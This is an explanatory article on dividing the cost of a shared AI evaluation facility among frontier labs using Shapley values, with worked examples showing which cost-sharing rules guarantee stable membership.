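# Shapley-value cost sharing for a shared AI evaluation facility

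## The shared testing facility and the decision each lab faces

Shapley-value cost sharing is a way to divide the cost of something that several parties share. Each party pays the cost it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the parties could join. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953, and economists have since applied it to airport runways, water projects and computer networks.

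A facility that tests AI models for several competing companies would raise the same problem of how to divide the cost. Here, a lab is a company that develops frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) and decides whether to join the facility and pay for it. A lab that finds its share too high can stay out or leave, and the remaining members must then cover the cost without it. Whether labs join and stay therefore depends partly on the formula that divides the bill.

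### Who tests frontier models now, and who pays

Evaluating a frontier model means running tests, before or after release, that show what it can do and how it behaves. Some measure whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Others measure whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get around them, or whether it keeps to its task when it works unattended. For tests of dangerous capabilities, labs often give evaluators a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes. With full safeguards, the model might refuse a dangerous request, and evaluators couldn't tell from the refusal whether it was capable of fulfilling it.

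Labs run most of the evaluations they cite. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards (the documents labs publish about new models) to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The mapping found few outside evaluators. The same ones appeared across labs, and some took money from labs whose models they helped test. The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. It also counts a quick automated benchmark the same as weeks of expert probing, so the 68% is not a share of effort or money.

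The outside evaluators have different sources of funding. Donations fund METR, a nonprofit that studies how well models act on their own, though labs have given it model access and tokens, the units in which they meter use. Its operating budget was around $8.2 million in 2025, according to *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, its entry in Impala's database of nonprofits. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so the 2025 figure probably understates its present size.

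Governments fund other testing centers. The main US one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet tell "exactly how much money is required". The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes a recent request that its officials report informally to a White House office.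 The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is much larger. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year from then to 2029/30.

Labs can also hire an evaluator directly. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluation typically happens when a lab opts in or commissions the work, so the lab controls the terms. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators inside their companies, and Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as a partner.

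Labs that submit models to outside testing mostly do so by choice, because the law still requires little of it. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that these audits cover compliance with the state's safety law, which is narrower than a full battery of model tests. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in the country's rules.

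### What a shared facility would contain and cost

A shared facility would need engineers, subject specialists, a library of tests, secure computers that can run unreleased models, and a way to keep each lab's information from the others. Its cost has four parts, which scale differently as more labs join.

Equipment and permanent staff are fixed costs. The facility needs a core team and a secure cluster whether it serves one lab or six, so each additional member spreads the expense. The budgets of METR, CAISI and the British institute give a rough scale, from under ten million dollars a year to several tens of millions, though all three also do research and none is exactly this kind of facility. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed a pooled fund to which each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose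 AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. Six contributors would provide $60 million to $300 million, which is in a similar range or higher. Koivula and Tlaie derived the figure from companies' spending on data centers and compared it with ordinary audit fees, rather than estimating the cost of tests.

Some equipment and expertise serve only certain labs. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments, for instance, and a lab whose models have weak biological or cyber capabilities may have no use for the specialists and secure rooms that a stronger model requires. Each such tier of equipment and expertise adds a fixed cost only for the labs that use it. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* argues that security testing and overall risk assessment require very different skills, and that having both in one organisation probably gains little. If so, nearly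 all the saving comes from labs sharing a tier rather than from housing several tiers in one facility.

Total per-test costs rise with each model a member submits. Automated tests are already a noticeable expense. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the main results on refining automated audits cost about $160,000 in calls to commercial models at list prices, and one comparison within the study cost $12,800. Work that needs human judgment and inside access is probably more expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the field of specialised outside auditors is still nascent, so this work is unlikely to have a settled market price yet. Sharing a facility does little to reduce per-test costs, because each lab's models need their own tests.

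The fourth part is the cost of secrecy, which makes sharing less attractive. A facility shared by several labs holds unreleased models from direct competitors, possibly with their safeguards off, so it needs separate storage, access controls and perhaps separate teams to protect each lab's models from the others. Outsiders also target evaluators. Attackers recently stole one of METR's keys for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The cost of secrecy is hard to estimate from public figures, but it plausibly grows faster than membership, because each new lab must be kept separate from every existing member.

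Kalkar and colleagues propose dividing a pooled fund into five accounts, a list that is a useful check on these four parts. One account pays for evaluations. The other four cover a reserve for replication and incident response, shared methods and training, public reporting, and administration, which includes security. Much of the money in those four accounts would pay for things that several labs use at once, and formulas differ in how they divide such joint costs.

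### From a standards body to six separate auditors

The idea of an industry-funded tester gained attention in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a US-led standards body. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that labs would fund the body, which would test frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. Hassabis modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokerage firms with their funding and under government oversight. He expected the body to need "substantial" funding, mostly from industry, to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for large-scale computing (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

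Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing an AI safety standards body before September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged coordination on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to launch the body at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

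In September, the working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself, which is the point that matters most for cost sharing. The fullest summary of the plan, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four intended tasks: supporting outside testing before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, guiding labs in carrying out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accrediting auditors. Some members of the group thought CAISI had too few resources for the job and wanted more tests in addition to its work. The group had not set the terms of membership either, and it did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open-source models. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, had already accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Authority does not appear to have launched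 by early December 2026. It might become a shared testing facility, or it might only certify people who test elsewhere.

Meanwhile, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have made different commitments under an accord they signed with the White House in September. On December 3, each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding.

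A shared facility has to compete with separate hiring. A lab's in-house cost is what it would spend to get comparable testing without the facility, whether through its own staff or an auditor it hires alone. A cheap private audit may not be comparable. Kalkar and colleagues warn that an evaluator who wants repeat business from a lab has a reason to be lenient, so the low price may partly reflect less thorough testing. The December pledges may lower in-house costs over time, because once a lab has found an auditor, negotiated access and built the connecting systems, renewing that contract costs less than starting again.

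### The labs' decision as a game

Game theory describes situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Here the players are the labs. Each lab can join the facility or stay out, and its payoff is what the testing is worth to it minus what it pays.

The cost function and the cost-sharing rule together determine what each lab pays. The cost function gives the cost of serving each possible set of member labs. The cost-sharing rule is a formula, fixed in advance, that gives each member's payment for every possible set. Budget balance requires the members' payments to add up exactly to the cost for every set that might form, including small ones, so that the facility needs no subsidy and makes no profit.

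An invented example with three labs shows how the four parts of the cost combine. Basic equipment and staff cost $12 million a year. Labs A and B both need a specialised tier that costs $6 million a year, and Lab C does not. Running the tests costs $2 million a year per lab, and keeping members' secrets from one another costs $1 million a year for each pair of members.

| Members | Equipment and staff | Special tier | Tests | Secrecy | Total cost |
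|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| C alone | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| A and B | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 23 |
| A and C, or B and C | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 23 |
| A, B and C | 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 27 |

Three separate facilities would cost 20 + 20 + 14 = 54, twice as much as one facility for all three. However, the costs in the secrecy column reduce the benefit of sharing. Lab C adds 3 to the bill when it joins A alone, but 4 when it joins A and B, because it must then be kept apart from two rivals.

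Testing is worth *v* to a lab, which would pay *h* to do it in-house or *p* to do it at the facility. A member's payoff is *v* − *p*. A lab that stays out gets the larger of *v* − *h*, from testing in-house, and zero, from going without. Joining is therefore at least as good as staying out when *p* is no more than the smaller of *v* and *h*. A lab that will have its models tested anyway, because of a law, a pledge or its own policy, need only compare *p* with *h*. This simple version assumes that a lab cares whether its rivals join only because their membership affects its own bill.

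Suppose that all three labs will test whether or not they share a facility, and that testing in-house would cost 15 for A, 15 for B and 8 for C. These costs are lower than that of a one-member facility, which may well be true in practice because a lab already owns computers and employs people who know its models. Suppose also that members split the shared facility's cost equally. If all three join, each pays 9, so Lab C leaves to test in-house for 8. Labs A and B then pay 11.5 each, which is more than before but still less than 15, so they stay. Lab C has no reason to return, because it would again pay 9.

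That outcome, with A and B in and C out, is a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning that each lab makes a definite choice and no lab would gain by changing its choice while the others keep theirs.

In a pure equilibrium, no lab chooses at random. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and choices has an equilibrium if players may randomise, so the labs always have an equilibrium in this wider, "mixed" sense. But an equilibrium that relies on randomising is of little use to the facility, which has to buy equipment and hire staff for a definite set of members. If two labs each joined independently with probability 0.6, both would be members 36% of the time, exactly one 48% of the time and neither 16% of the time. A lab that found itself the only member might well want to cancel, and it could do so at the next renewal. A stable membership list therefore requires a pure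 equilibrium, and under some cost-sharing rules none exists.

A lab defects when it declines to join the facility, or leaves it, because doing so leaves the lab better off given what the others do. The term does not imply cheating or a broken contract. Lab C defects under the equal split, and it is right to do so on its own figures. But this is wasteful, because C spends 8 on testing that the facility could have provided for an extra 4, and the three labs together spend 31 instead of 27. The only obstacle to the saving is a formula that charges C a third of the cost of a tier it never uses.

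## How the Shapley rule divides the cost and why an equilibrium follows

Under the Shapley value, Lab C would stay in that facility. Labs A and B would pay $10 million each and Lab C would pay $7 million, which is $1 million less than it would spend in-house. C's share would consist of a third of the basic equipment and staff ($4 million), its own tests ($2 million), and half the secrecy cost of each pair it belongs to ($1 million in total). It would pay nothing for the special tier. A and B would also gain from C staying, because they would pay $11.5 million each if C left.

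### The average over joining orders

A second example, without per-test or secrecy costs, makes the calculation easier to follow. The facility now has three tiers of equipment and staff, which cost $12 million, $8 million and $10 million a year. Lab A needs only tier 1, Lab B needs tiers 1 and 2, and Lab C needs all three. Serving A alone therefore costs 12, B alone 20 and C alone 30 (in millions of dollars a year, like all the figures below). Serving a group costs as much as serving its most demanding member alone.

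Suppose the labs join one at a time and each pays the cost it adds. If they join in the order A, B, C, A pays 12 for tier 1, B pays 8 for tier 2 and C pays 10 for tier 3. If C joins first, it pays the whole 30 and the others pay nothing. Each lab's Shapley value is its average payment over all six orders.

| Order of joining | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 8 | 10 |
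| A, C, B | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Average | 4 | 8 | 18 |

The rule uses the orders only to calculate each lab's share. The labs could all sign on the same day, and a lab would not pay less for signing last.

With more labs it is quicker to count sets than orders. Write *c*(*T*) for the cost of serving a set of labs *T*. For a lab *i* in a membership of *s* labs, Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing*, give the formula as

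share of *i* = sum over all *T* of [ *t*! (*s* − *t* − 1)! / *s*! ] × [ *c*(*T* and *i*) − *c*(*T*) ]

Here *T* runs over every set of members that leaves out *i*, including the empty set, and *t* is the number of labs in *T*. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the labs in *T* come before *i*, and the second is the cost that *i* adds when it joins *T*. Lab B, for example, comes first in a third of the orders and adds 20. It follows A alone in a sixth of them and adds 8. In the other half, C comes before B, so B adds nothing. B's share is therefore 20/3 + 8/6 = 8.

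### Dividing each tier among its users

When the cost comes in tiers, a shortcut is to split each tier equally among its users. This works because, in any order, the first user to arrive pays for the whole tier and later users pay nothing toward it, and each user is equally likely to be first. With all three labs in, each pays 4 toward tier 1, B and C each pay 4 toward tier 2, and C pays all 10 of tier 3. The same method gives the shares for any smaller group of labs.

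| Members | A pays | B pays | C pays | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 12 | – | – | 12 |
| B alone | – | 20 | – | 20 |
| C alone | – | – | 30 | 30 |
| A and B | 6 | 14 | – | 20 |
| A and C | 6 | – | 24 | 30 |
| B and C | – | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| A, B and C | 4 | 8 | 18 | 30 |

Economists first studied this pattern of costs at airports. Large aircraft need a longer runway than small ones, and a runway long enough for the largest serves all the others at no extra cost. In *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (1973), Littlechild and Owen found that an existing proposal for setting landing charges gave exactly the Shapley value. In *Aircraft Landing Fees* (1977), Littlechild and Thompson developed the idea further for airports with little congestion, where the main question is who should pay for building the runway.

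Ranchers who share an irrigation ditch have the same problem, since each needs the ditch only as far as their own land. According to Thomson (2014), in *Cost allocation and airport problems*, equal division of each segment has been used in practice for many years, and people new to the problem often come up with it themselves. That is an advantage for a testing facility, which could publish a price and a list of users for each tier without presenting the Shapley formula and its factorials.

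The runway model assumes that users line up by need, so that every user of tier 3 also uses tiers 1 and 2. Labs may not line up this way, since one might need biologists but no classified rooms, and another the reverse. The shortcut still works, because each piece of equipment has its own list of users and the Shapley value of a sum of costs is the sum of the Shapley values. The rule also splits the secrecy cost of separating two labs equally between them, because that cost arises when the later of the two joins and each is equally likely to be the later one. Lab C's 1 in the earlier example came from this split.

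Whether these shares are fair is a separate question. Thomson's survey covers several other ways to divide such a bill, and two of them give quite different shares here. One splits the cost as equally as possible without charging any group more than its own facility would cost, so each lab pays 10. The other, the nucleolus, makes the smallest saving of any group as large as possible, and the labs pay 6, 7 and 17.

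A common argument for the Shapley value starts from properties that a cost-sharing rule should have. *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees–Revisited* (Dubey, 1982) showed that it is the only rule for runway costs that satisfies a short list of natural properties. In the standard list, payments cover the cost exactly, a lab that never adds any cost pays nothing, labs with identical effects on cost pay the same, and a lab's share of two costs combined is the sum of its shares of each. A lab could reasonably object to paying the same as a rival with identical needs and ten times its wealth, but the argument from stability does not depend on resolving that objection.

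### One number for every possible membership

If each lab is charged what it adds to the cost of the full group, the charges rarely sum to the total cost. Hart and Mas-Colell therefore replaced the cost function with another function, the potential, whose increments do sum to the total cost. In *Potential, Value, and Consistency* (1989), they proved that exactly one such function exists and that its increments are the Shapley shares.

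Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, shows how to calculate it. Let *P*(*S*) be the potential of a membership *S*, and let *P* be zero when there are no members. Each lab is to pay *P*(*S*) minus the potential of the membership without that lab. If *S* has *s* members, their payments come to *s* × *P*(*S*) minus the sum of the potentials with one lab removed. Setting this equal to the cost and rearranging gives

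*P*(*S*) = [ *c*(*S*) + the sum of the potentials with one lab removed ] / *s*

The potential of a group therefore follows from those of smaller groups, starting with single labs:

- For A, B and C alone, the potential is just the cost: 12, 20 and 30.
- For A and B it is (20 + 12 + 20) / 2 = 26.
- For A and C it is (30 + 12 + 30) / 2 = 36.
- For B and C it is (30 + 20 + 30) / 2 = 40.
- For all three it is (30 + 26 + 36 + 40) / 3 = 44.

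Every share in the table of memberships is the difference between two of these numbers. When all three are members, A pays 44 − 40 = 4, B pays 44 − 36 = 8 and C pays 44 − 26 = 18. When only A and B are members, A pays 26 − 20 = 6 and B pays 26 − 12 = 14. The 44 is not an amount that anyone pays.

The potential is also the sum of the labs' entry payments if they join one at a time and each pays its Shapley share at the moment it joins. The order does not affect the sum: the payments are 12, 14 and 18 in the order A, B, C, and 30, 10 and 4 in the order C, B, A, and both sets total 44. *Computing Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Shapley Value Weighted Congestion Games* (Feldotto, Gairing and colleagues, 2017) defines the potential this way for a broader class of games, using an arbitrary order of players. Under most cost-sharing rules, the sum depends on the order. If A and B split their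 joint cost equally, the entry payments sum to 12 + 10 = 22 when A joins first and 20 + 10 = 30 when B does, so the sum does not give a single value for the pair.

Hart and Mas-Colell also used the potential to prove that the Shapley rule is consistent, meaning that if some labs settle on its terms and the rest reapply it to the remaining cost, their shares don't change. Suppose C signs on those terms, and A and B then reopen the division of what is left. If A were the only other member, C would pay 24 of the 30 and leave 6. If B were, C would pay 20 and leave 10. With both in, C pays 18 and leaves 12. A and B therefore face costs of 6 and 10 apart and 12 together, so sharing saves them 4. If they split that saving equally, they pay 4 and 8, as before. The Shapley value is the only rule that has this consistency and also splits the saving equally whenever only two labs share. The consistency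 could matter in contract talks because it means a lab gains nothing by holding out for a second round.

### Why the labs' changes must stop

So far the potential covers only costs, but to describe the labs' decisions it must also include what they gain from joining. A lab's limit, the most it will pay, is the smaller of what testing is worth to it and its in-house cost. For any set of members, the potential of the game is the sum of their limits minus the potential of the cost.

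When a lab joins, this number changes by the lab's limit minus its Shapley share, which equals the change in the lab's own payoff. When a lab leaves, both change by the same amount in the opposite direction. A single function of all the labs' choices therefore measures every lab's incentive to join or leave, even though the labs have different costs and limits. A game with such a function is called a potential game.

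Suppose the limits are 7 for A, 9 for B and 32 for C.

| Members | Sum of limits | Potential of the cost | Potential of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 7 | 12 | −5 |
| B | 9 | 20 | −11 |
| C | 32 | 30 | 2 |
| A and B | 16 | 26 | −10 |
| A and C | 39 | 36 | 3 |
| B and C | 41 | 40 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 48 | 44 | 4 |

Suppose the facility starts empty. C joins first because it would pay 30 and its limit is 32. B would not join C alone, since its share would be 10 and its limit is 9. A then joins for 6, which lowers B's share to 8, so B joins too. The game's potential rises from 0 to 2 when C joins, to 3 when A joins, and to 4 when B joins. No lab now gains by leaving, so having all three labs in the facility is a pure Nash equilibrium.

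Each of *n* labs is either in or out, so there are 2*ⁿ* possible memberships. The general proof starts from any of these and lets one lab at a time change its choice if it would gain by doing so. Each change raises the potential of the game, so the labs can never return to a membership they have left. Because there are finitely many memberships, the process must stop. It can stop only at a pure Nash equilibrium, because at any other membership some lab would still gain by changing its choice.

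Robert Rosenthal made this argument in 1973 for congestion games, in which the charge for using something depends only on how many others use it. A tier whose users split its cost equally fits that description. For each tier, Rosenthal's potential adds up the share one user would pay as the number of users grows from one to its actual value. This gives 12 + 6 + 4 for tier 1, 8 + 4 for tier 2 and 10 for tier 3, which again totals 44. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined potential games in general in 1996. They also showed, as Feldotto and colleagues note, that every potential game has the same structure as some congestion game.

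The proof does not require the facility to know any lab's limit, only to know its own costs and apply the rule. It does require that a lab's limit stay the same whichever rivals join, and that labs change their choices one at a time. Without the second condition, labs may never settle, even when a stable membership exists. Suppose there are only two labs, A and B, with limits of 10 and 16, and that A is in and B is out. A pays 12 and wants to leave, while B wants to join because it would pay 14. If both act on the same day, they swap places. B then pays 20 and wants to leave, A could join for 6, and they may keep swapping year after year. If B moves first instead, it joins and both labs stay. If A moves first, it leaves and B has no reason to join. A facility could avoid the problem by giving members different renewal dates.

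The result also covers labs with more choices than joining or staying out. In the model of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, each player picks from a list of resources and pays its share of every one it uses. A resource could be a whole facility or a single tier, so labs could choose between two rival facilities, or buy tier 1 from one and tier 2 from the other. Each resource has its own potential, and the sum of these potentials is a potential for the whole game. A lab's private valuation is treated as an extra resource that affects only that lab.

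### Weights and priority classes

The Shapley value distinguishes between labs only by their effect on costs. Labs might want to favour a member that lends staff or takes on risk early. Shapley proposed weighted versions of his rule for cases like this, and Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, extended them to allow a weight of zero.

The definition breaks the cost function into inclusion functions. The inclusion function of a set of labs, also called a unanimity game, equals 1 when every lab in the set is a member and 0 otherwise. Any cost function can be written in exactly one way as a sum of inclusion functions, each multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient of a set is its cost minus the coefficients of all the smaller sets inside it.

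| Set | Coefficient | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | Cost of A alone |
| B | 20 | Cost of B alone |
| C | 30 | Cost of C alone |
| A and B | −12 | Saving when A and B share tier 1 |
| A and C | −12 | Saving when A and C share tier 1 |
| B and C | −20 | Saving when B and C share tiers 1 and 2 |
| A, B and C | 12 | Correction, because the pairs count the saving on tier 1 three times and it occurs only twice |

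The ordinary Shapley value splits each coefficient equally among the labs in its set, so A pays 12 − 6 − 6 + 4 = 4, as before. The weighted Shapley value gives each lab a fixed positive weight and splits each coefficient in proportion to the weights.

When two labs share the facility, each pays the cost of serving it alone minus a share of the saving from joining, and the labs' weights determine those shares. A lab with three times the weight therefore usually pays less than three times as much. Suppose A has weight 1 and B has weight 3. Serving them separately would cost 12 and 20, and serving them together costs 20, so joining saves 12. A gets a quarter of the saving and pays 12 − 3 = 9, while B gets three quarters and pays 20 − 9 = 11. Splitting the total cost in the ratio 1 to 3 would instead charge them 5 and 15. Whatever the weights, A pays between 0 and 12 and B pays between 8 and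 20, so neither pays more than it would cost to serve alone.

The same thing happens with three labs. If C's weight doubles while A and B keep equal weights, C's share falls from 18 to about 14.7, while A's rises to 5 and B's to about 10.3. A greater weight raises a lab's share only when joining together adds to the cost, for example through secrecy, because the weights then divide an extra cost.

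A facility could also divide the price of each tier among the labs that use it in proportion to their weights. Thomson describes this rule for runways. It belongs to a second family, which Kalai and Samet regard as more suitable for dividing costs than the weighted Shapley values. With two labs, the two families give the same charges once each weight is replaced by its reciprocal. With three labs, the charges can differ. If A and B have equal weights and C has twice the weight of each, tier-by-tier division charges A 3, while the weighted Shapley value that agrees with it for every pair of labs charges A 2.8. Tier-by-tier division is therefore outside the family of weighted Shapley values, which Gopalakrishnan and colleagues proved to be the only budget-balanced family that guarantees an equilibrium in every game.

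The equilibrium guarantee also holds for weighted Shapley values, because they have a potential too. In the recursion, each smaller potential is multiplied by the weight of the lab removed, and the members' total weight replaces their number. A lab's share is then its weight times the difference between two potentials. In the example with weights 1 and 3, the potentials are 12 for A, 6⅔ for B and 15⅔ for both, so A pays 15⅔ − 6⅔ = 9 and B pays 3 × (15⅔ − 12) = 11. For the potential of the game, each lab's limit is divided by its weight before the limits are added. When a lab changes its choice, this potential and the lab's payoff no longer change by the same amount, but they still change in the same direction, which is enough for the proof.

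The generalized weighted Shapley value adds priority classes. Each coefficient is divided by weight among only the labs in its set that belong to the highest class present. Suppose C is in the top class, and A and B are in the class below with equal weights. C then receives all of the saving that involves it and pays 10, the cost of the tier that only it uses. A and B pay 6 and 14, just as they would without C. This could describe a facility whose founders pay the basic cost and charge a newcomer only for the cost it adds. The newcomer has priority over the founders in this case because priority means first claim on the savings.

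With classes, the potential becomes a list of numbers, one per class, and these lists are ordered as words are in a dictionary. A founder's improving move raises the first number, while a newcomer's raises the second and leaves the first unchanged. No sequence of improving moves can therefore return to its starting point, so an equilibrium still exists.

The theory doesn't determine the weights. Kalai and Samet suggest basing them on bargaining ability, patience or past experience, and show that in some cases the size of the group each player represents is a suitable weight. The labs would therefore have to negotiate the weights before the facility opens.

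### Charging each lab only what it adds

The marginal-contribution rule drops the averaging and charges each member the cost that would disappear if it left. This rule also produces a potential game, and the proof is even shorter. The potential is the sum of the members' limits minus the actual cost of serving them. When a lab joins, the potential changes by the lab's limit minus the cost it adds, which is again the change in the lab's payoff.

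This potential is the labs' total gain from the facility, so the membership with the largest total gain is always an equilibrium. The Shapley value doesn't guarantee that. Suppose that in the example with all three labs, B's limit is lowered to 7 and the others stay at 7 and 32. Under the Shapley value, A and C join, but B stays out because B's share would be 8. B then spends 7 on its own testing, although the facility could serve it at no extra cost. Under the marginal-contribution rule, B would pay nothing and join.

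The marginal-contribution rule doesn't collect enough to cover the facility's cost. With all three labs as members, the facility costs 30. Removing only A or only B would not lower that cost, so each pays nothing. C pays 10, because the facility would not need tier 3 without it. The other 20 would have to come from outside every year, perhaps from a government or a donor, but the labs would then no longer be paying for the facility jointly. The rule therefore cannot be used where budget balance is required.

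It is also easy to compute. A lab's payment depends on only two costs, with the lab and without it, whereas the Shapley value needs the cost of every set of members, and the number of sets doubles with each new lab. Feldotto and colleagues treat exact calculation as impractical for large games and estimate the shares from random samples. Ten labs form 1,024 sets, counting the empty one. An ordinary computer can process them in a moment, but the facility would need much longer to estimate the cost of each. If its costs come in tiers, it can skip those estimates, because a price and a list of users for each tier are enough to calculate every share.

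## Why other rules can leave no equilibrium

A facility could avoid the Shapley calculation by charging each lab in proportion to its size, as Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund would do based on capital spending. Such a fee is easy to explain and covers the cost exactly, but it can leave no stable membership, even with only two labs.

### A revenue-based fee that cycles

Suppose it costs 10 to serve Lab A alone, 6 to serve Lab B alone and 12 to serve both (in millions of dollars a year, as before). B has three times A's revenue, and the facility splits the joint bill in proportion to revenue, so A pays 3 and B pays 9. A will pay at most 5 for testing and B at most 7.

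| Members | A's charge | B's charge | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 if it joins | 6 if it joins | B joins, because 6 is below its limit of 7 |
| B | 3 if it joins | 6 | A joins, because 3 is below its limit of 5 |
| A and B | 3 | 9 | B leaves, because 9 is above its limit |
| A | 10 | 9 if it rejoins | A leaves, because 10 is above its limit |

The facility is then empty again, and B has the same reason to join as before. Staggered renewal dates helped when two labs kept swapping places, but they make no difference here because only one lab wants to move at each stage.

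The Shapley value splits the saving of 4 from joint service equally, so if both labs joined, A would pay 8 and B would pay 4. B joins the empty facility for 6 and has no reason to leave. A stays out because 8 is more than its limit. Every weighted Shapley value leads to the same membership, because B would pay between 2 and 6, which it accepts, and A would pay between 6 and 10, which is still too much. This is also the best outcome for the two labs together. They gain 1 in total when B is the only member and nothing when both join.

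Under the revenue fee, the labs cycle because A wants to share with B, while B wants to avoid A. A's charge falls by 7 when B joins, and B's rises by 3 when A joins. More generally, if A's share of the joint bill is *x*, A's charge changes by *x* − 10 when B joins, and B's changes by 6 − *x* when A joins. If *x* is below 6 or above 10, one charge rises and the other falls, and some pair of limits will produce a cycle. If *x* is between 6 and 10, neither charge rises and the labs always settle. The generalized weighted Shapley values allow exactly this range of shares. For two labs, then, no other budget-balanced rule guarantees an equilibrium, even with a single facility and a simple choice of joining or staying out.

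Splitting the cost equally can also leave no equilibrium. At the three-tier facility described earlier, Lab A costs 12 to serve alone, Lab C costs 30, and the two together cost 30. With an equal split, each pays 15 when both join, which is more than A would pay alone and less than C would. If A will pay at most 13 and C at most 20, the labs would repeatedly join and leave.

The facility can still take revenue into account if it uses revenue only to divide the cost that the labs share. In the first example, the equipment that only A needs costs 6, the equipment that only B needs costs 2, and the equipment that both need costs 4. Splitting the 4 in the ratio 1 to 3 gives charges of 7 for A and 5 for B, which are within the safe range.

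### Proportional shares of fixed costs

Dividing the price of each tier in proportion to weight therefore guarantees a pure equilibrium for two labs, because it gives the same charges as a weighted Shapley value. With three labs the two methods differ, and an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed. In *Network Design with Weighted Players*, Chen and Roughgarden (2007) built a three-player game with no pure equilibrium, in which players choose paths through a network and split the fixed cost of each link in proportion to their weights.

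A testing version with the same structure uses a facility with a core that costs 7.0 and two specialised suites, X for 7.2 and Y for 8.4. The labs have these options:

| Lab | Weight | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Core and Suite X | An outside tester for 11.3 |
| B | 1 | Core and Suite X, plus 1.3 to adapt its own systems | Core and Suite Y |
| C | 2 | Core and Suite Y | An outside tester for 10.3 |

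Suppose B uses Suite X. C would pay for all of Suite Y and at least two sevenths of the core, a total of at least 10.4, so it hires the outside tester. A would then pay four fifths of both the core and Suite X, or 11.36, so it also hires the outside tester. That leaves B paying the whole cost of 15.5, so it switches to Suite Y, where it would pay 15.4.

Suppose instead that B uses Suite Y. C can then share both the suite and the core, and pays at most 10.27, so it joins. A pays 7.2 for Suite X and 4.0 for its share of the core, 11.2 in total, so it joins too. B is paying 3.8 but would pay 3.74 in total if it shared Suite X with A, so it switches back. Neither choice by B can be part of an equilibrium.

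The weighted Shapley value that agrees with these charges for every pair of labs would divide the core slightly differently among all three. A would pay 4.27 instead of 4.0, B would pay 0.73 instead of 1.0, and C would still pay 2.0. Suite X would then cost A 11.47 in total, so A would stay with its outside tester, and B and C would settle in Suite Y.

B saves only 0.1 when it moves from X to Y, so even a small switching fee would stop this cycle. More generally, Chen and Roughgarden proved that there is always an outcome in which no player can cut its cost by more than a certain factor, if that factor may grow with the logarithm of the largest weight (taking the smallest weight as 1). They also built networks in which a slightly smaller factor is not enough. So if the weights are very unequal, a lab may gain much more by switching than a small fee would offset. An exact equilibrium can be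 missing even when the weights are almost equal, because the three-player construction still works.

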